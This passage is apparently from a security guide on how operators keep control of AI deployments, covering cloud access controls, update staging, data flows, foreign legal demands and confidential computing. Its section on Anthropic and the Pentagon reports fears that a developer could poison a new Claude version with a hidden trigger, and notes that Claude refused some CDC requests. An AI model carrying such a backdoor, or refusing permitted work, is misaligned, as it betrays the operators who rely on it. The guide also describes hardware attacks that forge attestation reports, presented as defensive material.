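In a rented cloud, the provider runs the gateway and keeps the records. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each offer something close to the procedure above, and their documentation describes the limits of each.

| | Microsoft Customer Lockbox (Azure) | Google Access Approval | Amazon Nitro System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Customer approves an engineer's request to reach its data | Customer approves the request; a companion service logs what Google's staff did and why | The servers have no login through which staff could reach a customer's virtual machine |
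| If the customer does not answer | The request expires after four days | Staff get no access by the normal route | There is nothing to approve |
| Main exceptions | Major outages, accidental exposure during troubleshooting, legal demands | Some outages, legal demands | Amazon services that do not run as the customer's own virtual machines |
| How the provider could bypass it | Use an exception, or change the software that decides when to ask | The same | Install altered Nitro software |

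Customer Lockbox lets the customer decide on access requests, unlike the internal Lockbox review that Microsoft mentioned to ProPublica, in which a Microsoft employee decides. Neither Microsoft nor Google can give the customer a veto over all access, because the provider's own control plane sends the requests. If the provider entered without asking, the customer would have no independent way to notice.

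Google also lets customers keep encryption keys outside its cloud and see a reason for each request its systems make to use one. Customers can refuse a request if they don't accept the reason, and Google cannot decrypt the stored data without the key. But Google supplies the reason, and withholding the key does not protect data that a machine is already processing.

Amazon's design is the strongest of the three against a curious or bribed employee, because it removes the login instead of restricting who can use it. Amazon hired the British security company NCC Group to review the design, and in 2023 the reviewers reported no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. They reviewed the architecture, so their findings cannot show what software a particular server is running today. Amazon writes and signs that software. A government that wanted access would have to make the company release an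 altered version, which would involve more people than using one engineer's login and be more likely to be discovered.

In June 2025, a month before the escort story, Microsoft announced an arrangement in which staff living in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers elsewhere, and a tamper-evident log records it. Its value depends on whether the European staff understand the engineers' commands. A customer should ask what qualifications the staff have and how many requests they have refused. Customers who want no remote access can buy a disconnected cloud.

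Independent review of documents is only a limited check on these systems. Microsoft's government cloud had an outside auditor, and in June 2016 it received approval to handle some of the most sensitive unclassified data under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services. Microsoft began using escorts at about the same time.

### Installing updates without handing over control

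As with signed boot, the maker's signature on an update does not show that the contents are safe. In 2020 Russian hackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build its network-monitoring product. They added a backdoor to an update before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the update.

Staged testing gives the operator a second check. It installs the update on a spare machine, repeats a fixed set of tests and looks for new network connections. If nothing seems wrong, it updates a few working machines, waits, and then updates the rest. The chance that the first group reveals a fault is:

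chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of machines that the fault affects and n is the number in the first group. A fault that affects 5 percent of machines has about a 64 percent chance of appearing among the first 20, and one that affects 1 percent has about an 18 percent chance. A backdoor that waits for a signal would probably not appear. Waiting still helps a little, because another customer or a security company may find the backdoor first.

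Staging works only if the operator can delay every kind of update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind, but this did not protect them, because the fault was in a data file that CrowdStrike sent to everyone. An operator should ask whether its right to delay covers data files and settings as well as programs.

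Delay has a cost, because most updates repair flaws. Once the maker publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then look for customers who have not installed it. Waiting is worthwhile when:

chance of a bad update × share that testing would catch × loss from a bad update > daily chance of attack × days of delay × loss from an attack

Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in 200 would cause €500,000 of damage and that a week of testing would catch 80 percent of these faulty updates. Testing would save an average of €2,000 per update. If the flaw that an update repairs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked each day, and an attack would cost €2 million, waiting a week costs an average of €1,400, so the operator should wait. If criminals are already using the flaw and the daily chance is 1 in 500, the average cost of waiting rises to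 €28,000. The operator should then install the repair after a few hours of testing, or disconnect the affected part until it can do so.

An operator has fewer of these choices in a cloud, where the provider decides when to patch the hypervisor. Many suppliers of hosted models let an operator stay on a specific dated version, but only until the supplier retires it. Before then, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same questions and see where the answers differ.

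### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the next version of Claude

In 2026 two American courts examined how much influence a developer keeps over a model after a customer has installed it. The developer, Anthropic, is American and its customer was the US Defense Department, so the case did not involve orders from a foreign government.

The department used versions of Anthropic's model Claude built for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

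The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere during a military operation. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with the company, declared on 17 March that its leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. Anthropic answered that once the department or a contractor has installed the model, the company cannot change it, stop it or see the prompts. The government did not rebut this evidence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A week later Michael made a second declaration that discussed only the risk from updates.

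The dispute then centred on future versions of Claude. Anthropic cannot update Claude with a small patch, as it could with ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The government feared that the company might poison a new version or train it to refuse military tasks. The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government also pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, and that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

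Anthropic replied that the department and its cloud providers test every version before using it, and that the department could stop buying from the company. Anthropic had also told the department that it did not object to the operation. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the refusals.

On 27 August the California district court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. She noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque, and it did not explain in its record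 why testing before installation would be insufficient.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude through training, so the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would not work as expected. They rejected keeping an old version as a solution because the department could not use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that the law was meant for subversion and deceit, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

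The courts disagreed less than their rulings suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law, and it did not rely on any access to Claude after installation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the appeals court's reading could cover any company that can send out an update or cut off a customer for not paying. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

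The appeals court's worry about new versions is technically sound, but it applies to every developer. Testing can show that a new version refuses a task the operator needs, but it could miss a hidden trigger. The California findings are more reassuring about versions already installed, because a developer cannot switch off a fixed set of weights on someone else's machines. Customers of an ordinary hosted model lack that protection. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can intervene during use, whereas the national security version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

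### Signs that access control is failing

An auditor can begin by asking the operator's managers who maintains the system and from which countries. It is a warning sign if they don't know. When ProPublica asked the Pentagon's own IT agency about escorts, a spokesperson replied that "literally no one seems to know anything about this". Other warning signs are a supplier's security plan that omits where its engineers are located and a job advertisement for reviewers that treats technical skill as optional.

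The auditor can learn more from the records of approved sessions. Reviewers who have never refused a request, or who approve long scripts within seconds, are probably not reading what they approve. To check, the auditor can pick ten commands from the log and ask the reviewer what each one did. The operator cannot trace a malicious command to its source if the log names only the person who typed it and not the engineer who wrote it.

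Comparing separate records can expose access that nobody approved. Every login should match a ticket, every engineer's visit should match an entry in the building's register, and every software version in use should match an approval. Common failures include supplier accounts that still work after the job has ended, emergency accounts that staff open every week, and emergency accounts whose sessions nobody has reviewed. The auditor should also ask what happened to warnings from staff. The escort who spoke to ProPublica had raised concerns with Microsoft over several years, and the company had repeatedly thanked the escort.

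The most direct test is to try to get a bad command past the reviewer. With the operator's permission, the auditor gives an engineer several harmless scripts with misleading names, and the engineer submits them during ordinary sessions. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of such scripts has about a 3 percent chance of catching ten in a row.

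## Tracing where data travels and which governments can demand it

An operator that checks every engineer's session on its own servers can still lose track of its data when a program sends a prompt to someone else's servers. To learn who could read that prompt, the operator has to trace it through each machine that handles it and find out which governments could order the companies involved to hand over a copy.

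### One request to a hosted model

Suppose the health authority in the invented example had chosen the US developer's hosted model. A doctor clicks a button, and the authority's program fetches the patient's record, adds an instruction to summarise it and sends both to the developer. The text is readable on the doctor's computer and inside the program, which may copy it into an error log before sending it.

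The program encrypts the connection, so a telecoms company carrying the traffic can see its destination, timing and approximate size but not its contents. The first server working for the developer, which may belong to a separate network company, decrypts the request and normally encrypts it again for the next leg. A load balancer picks a group of machines with spare capacity, and a gateway checks the customer's account and measures the text for billing. Many services also pass the prompt to a smaller model that checks for forbidden uses, and this model needs readable text too.

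On the model server, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words represented by numbers. Anyone with the model's token list can turn the numbers back into words, so this step does not hide the text. The answer returns along much the same route and can be read at the same points.

Each of these machines may hold the text for only a few seconds, so a spy would have to be watching at the time. Stored copies are easier to obtain, because an intruder or a curious employee can read them, or a court can demand them, weeks later.

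| Stored copy | Why the supplier keeps it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | To avoid repeating work on a passage that many prompts share, usually for minutes or hours | Turn caching off, or keep patient data out of the shared passage |
| Misuse-monitoring store | To let software and staff look for forbidden uses | Ask for an exemption or a shorter period |
| Conversation history and uploaded files | To let users continue earlier work | Turn storage off, or delete the files on a schedule |
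| Technical logs | To find faults and calculate bills | Ask which entries can contain text |
| Backups | To recover from accidents | Ask how long copies survive after deletion |

The main services have differed in what they keep. In 2025 OpenAI kept most business customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, though approved customers could opt out of storage. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, could also keep them for up to 30 days, and its staff could read text that automatic checks had flagged. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, those staff were also located in the area. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers, did not store prompts by default or show them to the developers. Suppliers often revise these terms and may set different ones for particular models or features, so an operator should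 read the current terms for each feature it uses and save a dated copy.

The retention period determines how much one breach or one legal order could expose:

records in storage = requests per day × days kept

If the authority's doctors request 2,000 summaries a day and the supplier keeps each for 30 days, about 60,000 are in storage at any time.

A court can also require a supplier to keep data for longer. In May 2025, a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve answers that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary business customers who used the models through OpenAI's API, but not those whose text OpenAI had agreed never to store. OpenAI's duty to keep new material ended that September. A promise to delete data therefore protects customers less than an agreement never to store it.

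### Weights in a rented cloud

If the authority rents machines in a foreign cloud region instead, its fine-tuned weights follow a shorter path than a prompt but stay exposed for longer. The authority uploads them over an encrypted connection, and the storage service encrypts them on disk, by default with a key that the provider manages. When a virtual machine starts, the storage service decrypts the files and the machine loads them into its own memory and then the accelerator's. The weights stay readable there for as long as the model runs, which could be months. Copies may also remain in disk snapshots, in files saved during fine-tuning, or in a second region if automatic replication is on.

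A thief can take the weights at any point in those months and needs to succeed only once. The limit on outbound speed described earlier would not stop the provider's administrators, because they already work inside the network. A 70-gigabyte model takes about six seconds to copy over an internal connection of 100 gigabits per second.

### How data leaves the expected region

Accelerators are expensive, so suppliers like to send each request wherever one is idle. In 2025 Azure customers could have OpenAI's models process their prompts in a single region, anywhere in a larger zone such as the EU, or anywhere in the world that Microsoft ran the model. Stored data stayed in the customer's chosen area in all three cases, so a buyer who asked only about storage would have missed the difference. Bedrock could also spread requests across regions, within Europe or worldwide, depending on the customer's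 settings. The worldwide options tended to offer more capacity, which gave programmers a reason to choose them.

Microsoft makes a broader promise to its European customers. According to PPC Land, Pierre Lagarde, the company's technical director for the French public sector, told senators in June 2025 that a contractual guarantee had kept their data in the EU since January, including during transit and processing. An operator should ask whether the guarantee covers the AI service and settings it uses.

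A support ticket can take data out of the region even when requests are routed correctly. A programmer who reports a bad summary will naturally attach the prompt that produced it, and the ticket system may be in another country and have its own staff and retention period. Telemetry can also take data out, in error reports or in file names that include patients' names.

Data can also leave through the tools a model uses. For example, a model checking a drug interaction might include the patient's age, town and rare diagnosis in a web search. The search company then receives those details under its own terms, which the authority may never have read. The authority can allow only tools it has approved, and have its own program remove identifying details from each query before sending it.

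To look for such leaks, the authority can create a record for a fictional patient, with a name that occurs nowhere else, and run it through the system. Staff then search outgoing queries, telemetry, tickets and logs for the name. They can also put a unique web address in the record and monitor whether anyone opens it. Neither test would reveal a copy that stays inside the supplier's own systems.

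### The CLOUD Act and the emails in Dublin

The best-known US law on obtaining data from servers abroad through the companies that run them grew out of a dispute over emails in Ireland. In December 2013, an American judge issued a warrant to Microsoft in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Ireland said it would consider a request under an existing legal assistance treaty.

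Microsoft lost in the lower courts but won on appeal in 2016 because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not mention data abroad. The US government took the case to the Supreme Court. In March 2018, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which Microsoft supported, and the government obtained a new warrant under it.

The US CLOUD Act amends the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer the public electronic communications or remote storage and processing. That probably includes suppliers of hosted models. These companies must produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if it is stored abroad. Investigators can demand messages, stored documents, and information about customers and their connections. They generally need a warrant to get the content of messages and documents, which means persuading a judge that there is good reason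 to expect evidence of a crime. The FBI can demand some subscriber and billing records without a judge's prior approval.

In an opinion for the German interior ministry, legal scholars at the University of Cologne found that American courts interpret "control" broadly, so a company controls a document if one of its executives can arrange for someone to send it. A redacted version became public in December 2025 after a freedom-of-information request. On this reading, a local subsidiary does not by itself protect the customer, because a court could order an American parent company to obtain data from its German subsidiary and could fine or otherwise punish the parent for refusing.

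Choosing a European company doesn't always avoid American jurisdiction, because US courts look at how much business a company does in the US. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht, the opinion cites a German software firm that earned about $200,000 from some 150 American customers over several years. A US court decided this was enough for it to hear a case against the firm. But the case was a trademark dispute between two companies, so it is weaker evidence that prosecutors could obtain a customer's files from Germany.

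The Act gives providers a specific but narrow ground for challenge. The customer must be neither an American nor a US resident, and disclosure must break the law of a country that has signed a data-access agreement with the United States. Only Britain and Australia have such agreements in force, according to datenrecht. If these conditions are met, the court must weigh the interests of both countries. A provider with a French or German customer can still ask the court to respect foreign law under an older doctrine called comity, but the judge has wide discretion.

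Obeying a foreign order for personal data may also be illegal in Europe. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate, cites Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, which recognises such an order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A provider could therefore face penalties in Europe for obeying the order and in the country that issued it for refusing.

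### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act serves intelligence agencies rather than criminal investigators. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify which categories of foreign intelligence the agencies may collect. A special court reviews the rules in secret but does not approve each target. The agencies can then require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners they reasonably believe are outside the United States. The Cologne scholars think Section 702 covers all cloud services and data centres, so an operator should assume that its prompts are covered too.

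Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024. Two years earlier, the special court had agreed with a data-centre company that it was not the kind of business the law described. The new definition covers almost any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for hotels, restaurants and a few others. According to datenrecht, Congress later narrowed it somewhat, but the exact limits are classified. An operator that keeps its own servers in an American company's building should therefore include that company in its inventory.

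Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued under a certification that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Providers still have to comply. The court's orders run until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House voted in April to renew the law until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill, which may also include the Chip Security Act.

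The legal effect of Section 702's lapse is less certain than its practical effect. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the judiciary committee, predicted "high-stakes litigation" and a possible pause in collection, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. But in November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the volume of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially, though he still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to cooperate. It is safer for foreign operators to plan as though Section 702 were still in force. The proposed reforms would do little for them, because much of the argument in Congress is about searches for Americans' data.

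American agencies can also collect data abroad under Executive Order 12333 without asking any provider. The Cologne scholars say the agencies do this by exploiting security flaws, under conditions that are not public. Moving to a local provider offers no legal protection against this, and could make the data easier to collect if the provider's security is poor.

A later order, from 2022, requires American electronic surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and lets Europeans complain to a review body. The European Commission relied partly on this order when it approved transfers of personal data to certified US companies in 2023. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. In September 2025 an EU court rejected a first challenge to the current arrangement, brought by the French politician Philippe Latombe.

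### China and Europe have such powers too

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is worded more broadly than either American law. Article 7 obliges citizens and companies to support and assist intelligence work, and article 10 lets intelligence agencies operate inside and outside the country. A French Senate inquiry into TikTok concluded that the two articles together gave reason to fear that Chinese companies would pass foreigners' data to the agencies. The passages Richard quotes mention neither a warrant nor a way to challenge a demand. An operator that sends prompts to a Chinese company's hosted model therefore has little basis for estimating how often the agencies make such demands. If the operator instead downloads the company's open-weight model and runs that model on its own machines, it doesn't have to send the company any prompts.

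European governments can also demand data across borders. Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence, adopted in 2023, has allowed one member state's authorities to order a provider serving the EU to produce data wherever it is stored. Orders for content need a judge's approval. A Google executive testified that the company receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80 percent of them. That total covers all kinds of requests and does not show how many concern business customers. The French prime minister can also authorise intelligence services to monitor communications to and from other countries.

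In early 2025, Britain reportedly ordered Apple in secret to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British users. An American or Indian company that rents European servers should therefore make the same legal checks as a European company that rents American ones. The courts and safeguards differ, but all of these governments can make demands of the providers.

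### What providers have disclosed

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, then director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, and he answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it." The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through the body that buys for schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

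Carniaux also said that Microsoft's contracts commit it to resist requests that are not well founded, and that its published reports showed no European company affected in recent years. His answer described what the law could require, and was not evidence that Microsoft had handed over any French data. The Sénat inquiry's summary report, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, still criticised the state for hosting its health-research data with Microsoft under a temporary arrangement, which was meant to last two years and had lasted about six.

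Microsoft, Google and Amazon testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry on 13 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said the company had never disclosed data from European public administrations. She knew of one disclosure of a private company's data in the past three years, but didn't say where that company was based. If it was European, either the disclosure came after Carniaux's testimony or his account was incomplete.

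Amazon's representative, Arnaud David, said that no request, including secret ones, had led the company to give the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said US law prevented the company from giving exact numbers for intelligence orders, and pointed to a published range of 0 to 500, which is hard to compare with the other companies' answers.

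Latombe, who chaired the hearing, doubted that anyone could publish an exact count of requests that were partly secret. He added that if the companies never handed anything over, it was hard to see why Congress kept debating Section 702. His colleague Cyrielle Chatelain repeatedly asked whether the companies would have to comply once they had lost every appeal. Google said it obeys the courts in every country where it operates. Microsoft and Amazon again cited their record and technical measures that would prevent them from complying, and Chatelain took this as a yes.

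Providers generally say in their defence that orders for foreign business data are rare and that they contest them. De Bilbao stressed that the CLOUD Act does not permit bulk access, and said Microsoft had won a case in US federal court over an order under the surveillance act. The counts support the claim that orders are rare, at least for ordinary customers. A hospital is far more likely to lose records to criminals than to an American warrant. The figures are less reassuring for a foreign ministry or an arms manufacturer, because intelligence agencies have more reason to target them and their cases are the least likely to become public. The counts also exclude any data the agencies take without the provider's help.

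### Keeping the keys away from the provider

Providers also point out that they cannot disclose data they cannot read. De Bilbao said Microsoft could not supply data if the encryption keys were in the customer's own vault. This approach works well for stored files. The operator encrypts its model weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a master key held outside the cloud. Someone who copies the disk gets only encrypted files.

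To run the model, however, the virtual machine sends the outside key manager a request to unlock the data key. The manager checks the request and returns the key, and the machine decrypts the weights into memory. The prompts are also readable at that point, so whoever controls the hypervisor could copy the prompts, the weights or the data key. The operator can refuse the next request for the key, but it can't take back copies already made.

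| Who holds the master key | What the provider could read in storage | What the provider could read while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Everything | Everything |
| The customer, through the provider's own key service | Nothing under the normal rules; everything if the provider bypasses them | Everything |
| The customer or another company, outside the provider's cloud | Only files whose data key it has obtained | Everything |

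The last column assumes that nothing protects the machine's memory. The operator can do less with a hosted model because the supplier owns the weights and receives each prompt in readable form. An outside key may protect stored conversations and uploaded files if the service supports one.

Richard reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption an inadequate defence against foreign legal orders, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. Storing the keys with a separate company, such as Thales, addresses that objection, but the operator then has to ask which governments can give orders to that company. The operator also needs a secure spare copy of the master key, because losing the only copy would make the operator's encrypted files permanently unreadable. If the key manager fails, the model may not restart.

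The Cologne scholars also raise a legal doubt about providers that cannot decrypt their customers' data. Such a provider would probably not have to disclose the data. But American courts can require companies to preserve information that they know may matter in later proceedings, and a provider that deliberately locks itself out of the data might face fines or prosecution. An operator that encrypts its files before uploading them seems safer, because the provider never has a readable version to preserve.

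The health authority should therefore keep its master key outside the foreign cloud to protect its stored weights, logs and backups. But this wouldn't satisfy its rule that foreign suppliers must be unable to read patient records. While the model writes a summary, the patient's record is readable in the memory of the provider's machine, unless the processor keeps that memory encrypted.

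## Keeping the machine's owner out with confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware features, found in many recent server processors, that keep data encrypted in memory so that the machine's owner cannot read the data while the machine processes it. The protected area of the processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and in a cloud it usually holds a whole virtual machine. The provider's hypervisor still starts and stops that virtual machine, but anyone who uses the hypervisor to read its memory sees only encrypted data.

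Intel's confidential computing technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia added a matching feature to its accelerators with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The accelerator's protection works only together with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). An operator that wants to protect a model on Nvidia chips therefore relies on two chip makers.

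### From start-up to the release of the key

Suppose the health authority rents a server in a foreign cloud region, uploads its fine-tuned weights in encrypted form, and keeps the key in its own building. The provider's hypervisor starts a protected virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how, on an AMD server, a small separate processor on the main processor's chip creates a random encryption key for that virtual machine alone. The memory controller uses this second key to encrypt everything on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor never receives the memory key, and the hardware detects attempts by the hypervisor to swap or replay parts of the memory.

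The processor also measures the software by computing a hash of the starting image before the operating system inside starts. The authority computed the same hash when it built the image and kept it for comparison.

Next, the accelerator enters its protected mode. Its security processors check Nvidia's signatures on their firmware, and a firewall blocks the rest of the server from the accelerator's protected memory and most of its controls. The accelerator and the virtual machine set up temporary keys to encrypt the data that passes between them. Accelerators from the newer Blackwell generation can also encrypt traffic to one another.

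The authority's verifier now sends a random number and asks for evidence. Both chips return signed reports, and the number shows that the reports are new. On an Intel server, the processor passes its measurements to a small protected program, which signs them with a key that Intel has certified (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, *PAL*M*, 2026). On an AMD server, a separate processor signs with a key derived from fuses set in the factory. Each Nvidia accelerator derives its signing key from its firmware and a secret that Nvidia burns into the chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects the same kind of accelerator report. The virtual machine also creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in its report and keeps the private key inside the protected memory.

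To check the Nvidia report, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the accelerator's measurements with reference values downloaded from Nvidia, and the virtual machine's measurement with the hash that the authority computed. It should also reject outdated firmware and any machine in debugging mode, because that mode weakens the protection.

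The authority's key service sends the key to the weights only if every check succeeds, and it encrypts that key with the virtual machine's public key. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for large groups of servers that works in this order and never stores the key where the cloud's control plane could read it. If the provider starts an altered program, the hash changes and the key service withholds the key. The authority's program should make the same checks before it sends the first patient record.

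| Signed item | What the signature shows | Who holds the root key |
|---|---|---|
| Processor report | A genuine processor started a protected virtual machine from an image with this hash | Intel or AMD |
| Accelerator report | A genuine accelerator is running this firmware in this mode | Nvidia |
| Reference values for the accelerator | Nvidia issued this firmware | Nvidia |
| Result from a hosted verification service | The service checked the reports against a policy | The company that runs the service |
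| The operator's list of approved images | The operator accepts this software | The operator |

The two chip reports alone do not show that the processor and the accelerator are in the same server. The software inside the virtual machine has to establish that, and the authority relies on the processor's report to identify that software.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on one server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Each workload ran with the protection on and with it off, using the same disks and accelerators. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software and benefits if the measured slowdown is small, but they published bad results as well as good ones.

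| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model on one accelerator, with patched software | About 1%; 6.5% at worst |
| 8-billion-parameter model on one accelerator, with standard software | 34–39% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four accelerators | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| The same model on eight accelerators, with short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13%; 24% in one lower-precision test |

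The accelerator's calculations take almost exactly as long as before. The delay comes from communication. Each command from the processor to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer, because it travels over an encrypted channel. A language model writes one token at a time, and ordinary software may send many commands for each step:

added time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

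In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step. That predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured 2.28, on a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and sending them as a bundle. The 34–39 percent slowdown instead occurred because the standard software stopped to copy each token back before starting the next step. A patch removes that wait, but it was not yet a standard part of the common programs for running models. An operator should therefore ask for measurements from the exact software version it will use.

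Spreading a model over several accelerators slows it in a way that better software cannot fix, because the accelerators must encrypt the data they send one another. Most of this traffic occurs while the model processes the question, so a longer answer spreads the delay over more tokens. On eight accelerators, the slowdown fell from 14 percent with 256-token answers to about 1 percent with 2,048-token answers. Using four accelerators instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94 percent of the speed.

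The health authority wants short summaries of long records, a kind of work that has high overhead under confidential computing. If it uses several accelerators, it should plan for a performance loss of 10 to 15 percent. But its 70-gigabyte model would fit on a single B200, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, and the loss should then be a few percent at most.

The benchmark covers only one server and leaves out the time needed to start the protected machine and check its reports. Loading the weights is also much slower with protection. At the measured speeds, 70 gigabytes would take 7 to 20 seconds to reach the accelerator, compared with less than 2 seconds without protection, though this delay matters only at start-up. A more lasting problem is that Nvidia disables its detailed performance-tracing tools in protected mode because they could leak data, so engineers have less information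 for diagnosing slow performance.

### What outsiders could examine in Nvidia's design

Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, investigated whether it does on an H100 attached to an AMD server. Nvidia has published the source code of its main driver, so they could modify it to record what it sent to the H100. They also read the certificates and reports and tested what a dishonest host could reach.

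The firewall did most of what Nvidia claims. The researchers read all 4.2 million positions in the accelerator's control area from the host. With protection on, 99.78 percent returned zero and 0.19 percent returned an error code. The remaining 1,042 returned actual values. Nvidia does not document what those positions do, so the researchers could not tell whether leaving them open is dangerous.

The researchers then studied six routes by which data travels between the processor and the accelerator. On the route for management commands, the chips encrypted the contents but left the labels around them readable. A dishonest host could follow the progress of commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. On another route, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size. The researchers reported these leaks to Nvidia. None of the leaks exposed a prompt or a model's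 weights.

Gu and colleagues could not assess the route that carries prompts and weights. It runs through CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its accelerators, and the relevant parts are closed-source, so they could only reason about how CUDA ought to protect the data. They also could not inspect the firmware inside the chip or test protection across several accelerators, which their equipment did not support. Nvidia's public material is inconsistent about which of the chip's internal processors produces the attestation report. The study is good evidence that the design is serious, but an operator still has to trust Nvidia on the most important part, the protection of prompts and weights along that route.

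### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In September and October 2025, university researchers announced three attacks on confidential computing that use cheap devices attached to a server's memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | Protection affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Extracted a key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Gained access to protected memory |
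| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel attestation keys and secrets from an AMD virtual machine; passed Nvidia's attestation without protection |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine. It still matters because, according to Intel's setup guide, the small program that signs TDX reports runs inside SGX. SecurityWeek reported that the WireTap team built its device from second-hand electronics. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, said the attack gets past the fixes Intel and AMD made after an earlier attack.

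TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI because it works on current equipment. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 generation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the list. The researchers forged the processor's report and presented a genuine Nvidia accelerator report from a different computer as their own, without breaking into the accelerator itself. A customer would have seen two seemingly valid reports and sent its key to a machine with no protection.

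All three attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server processors. Intel's early version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but could cover only 512 megabytes. To cover a terabyte, Intel adopted weaker encryption that hides the data from other software but gives much less protection against anyone who can read or alter the traffic between the processor and its memory chips. Earlier work estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost about $170,000, and defenders of the technology used to argue that the attack needed a specialised laboratory.

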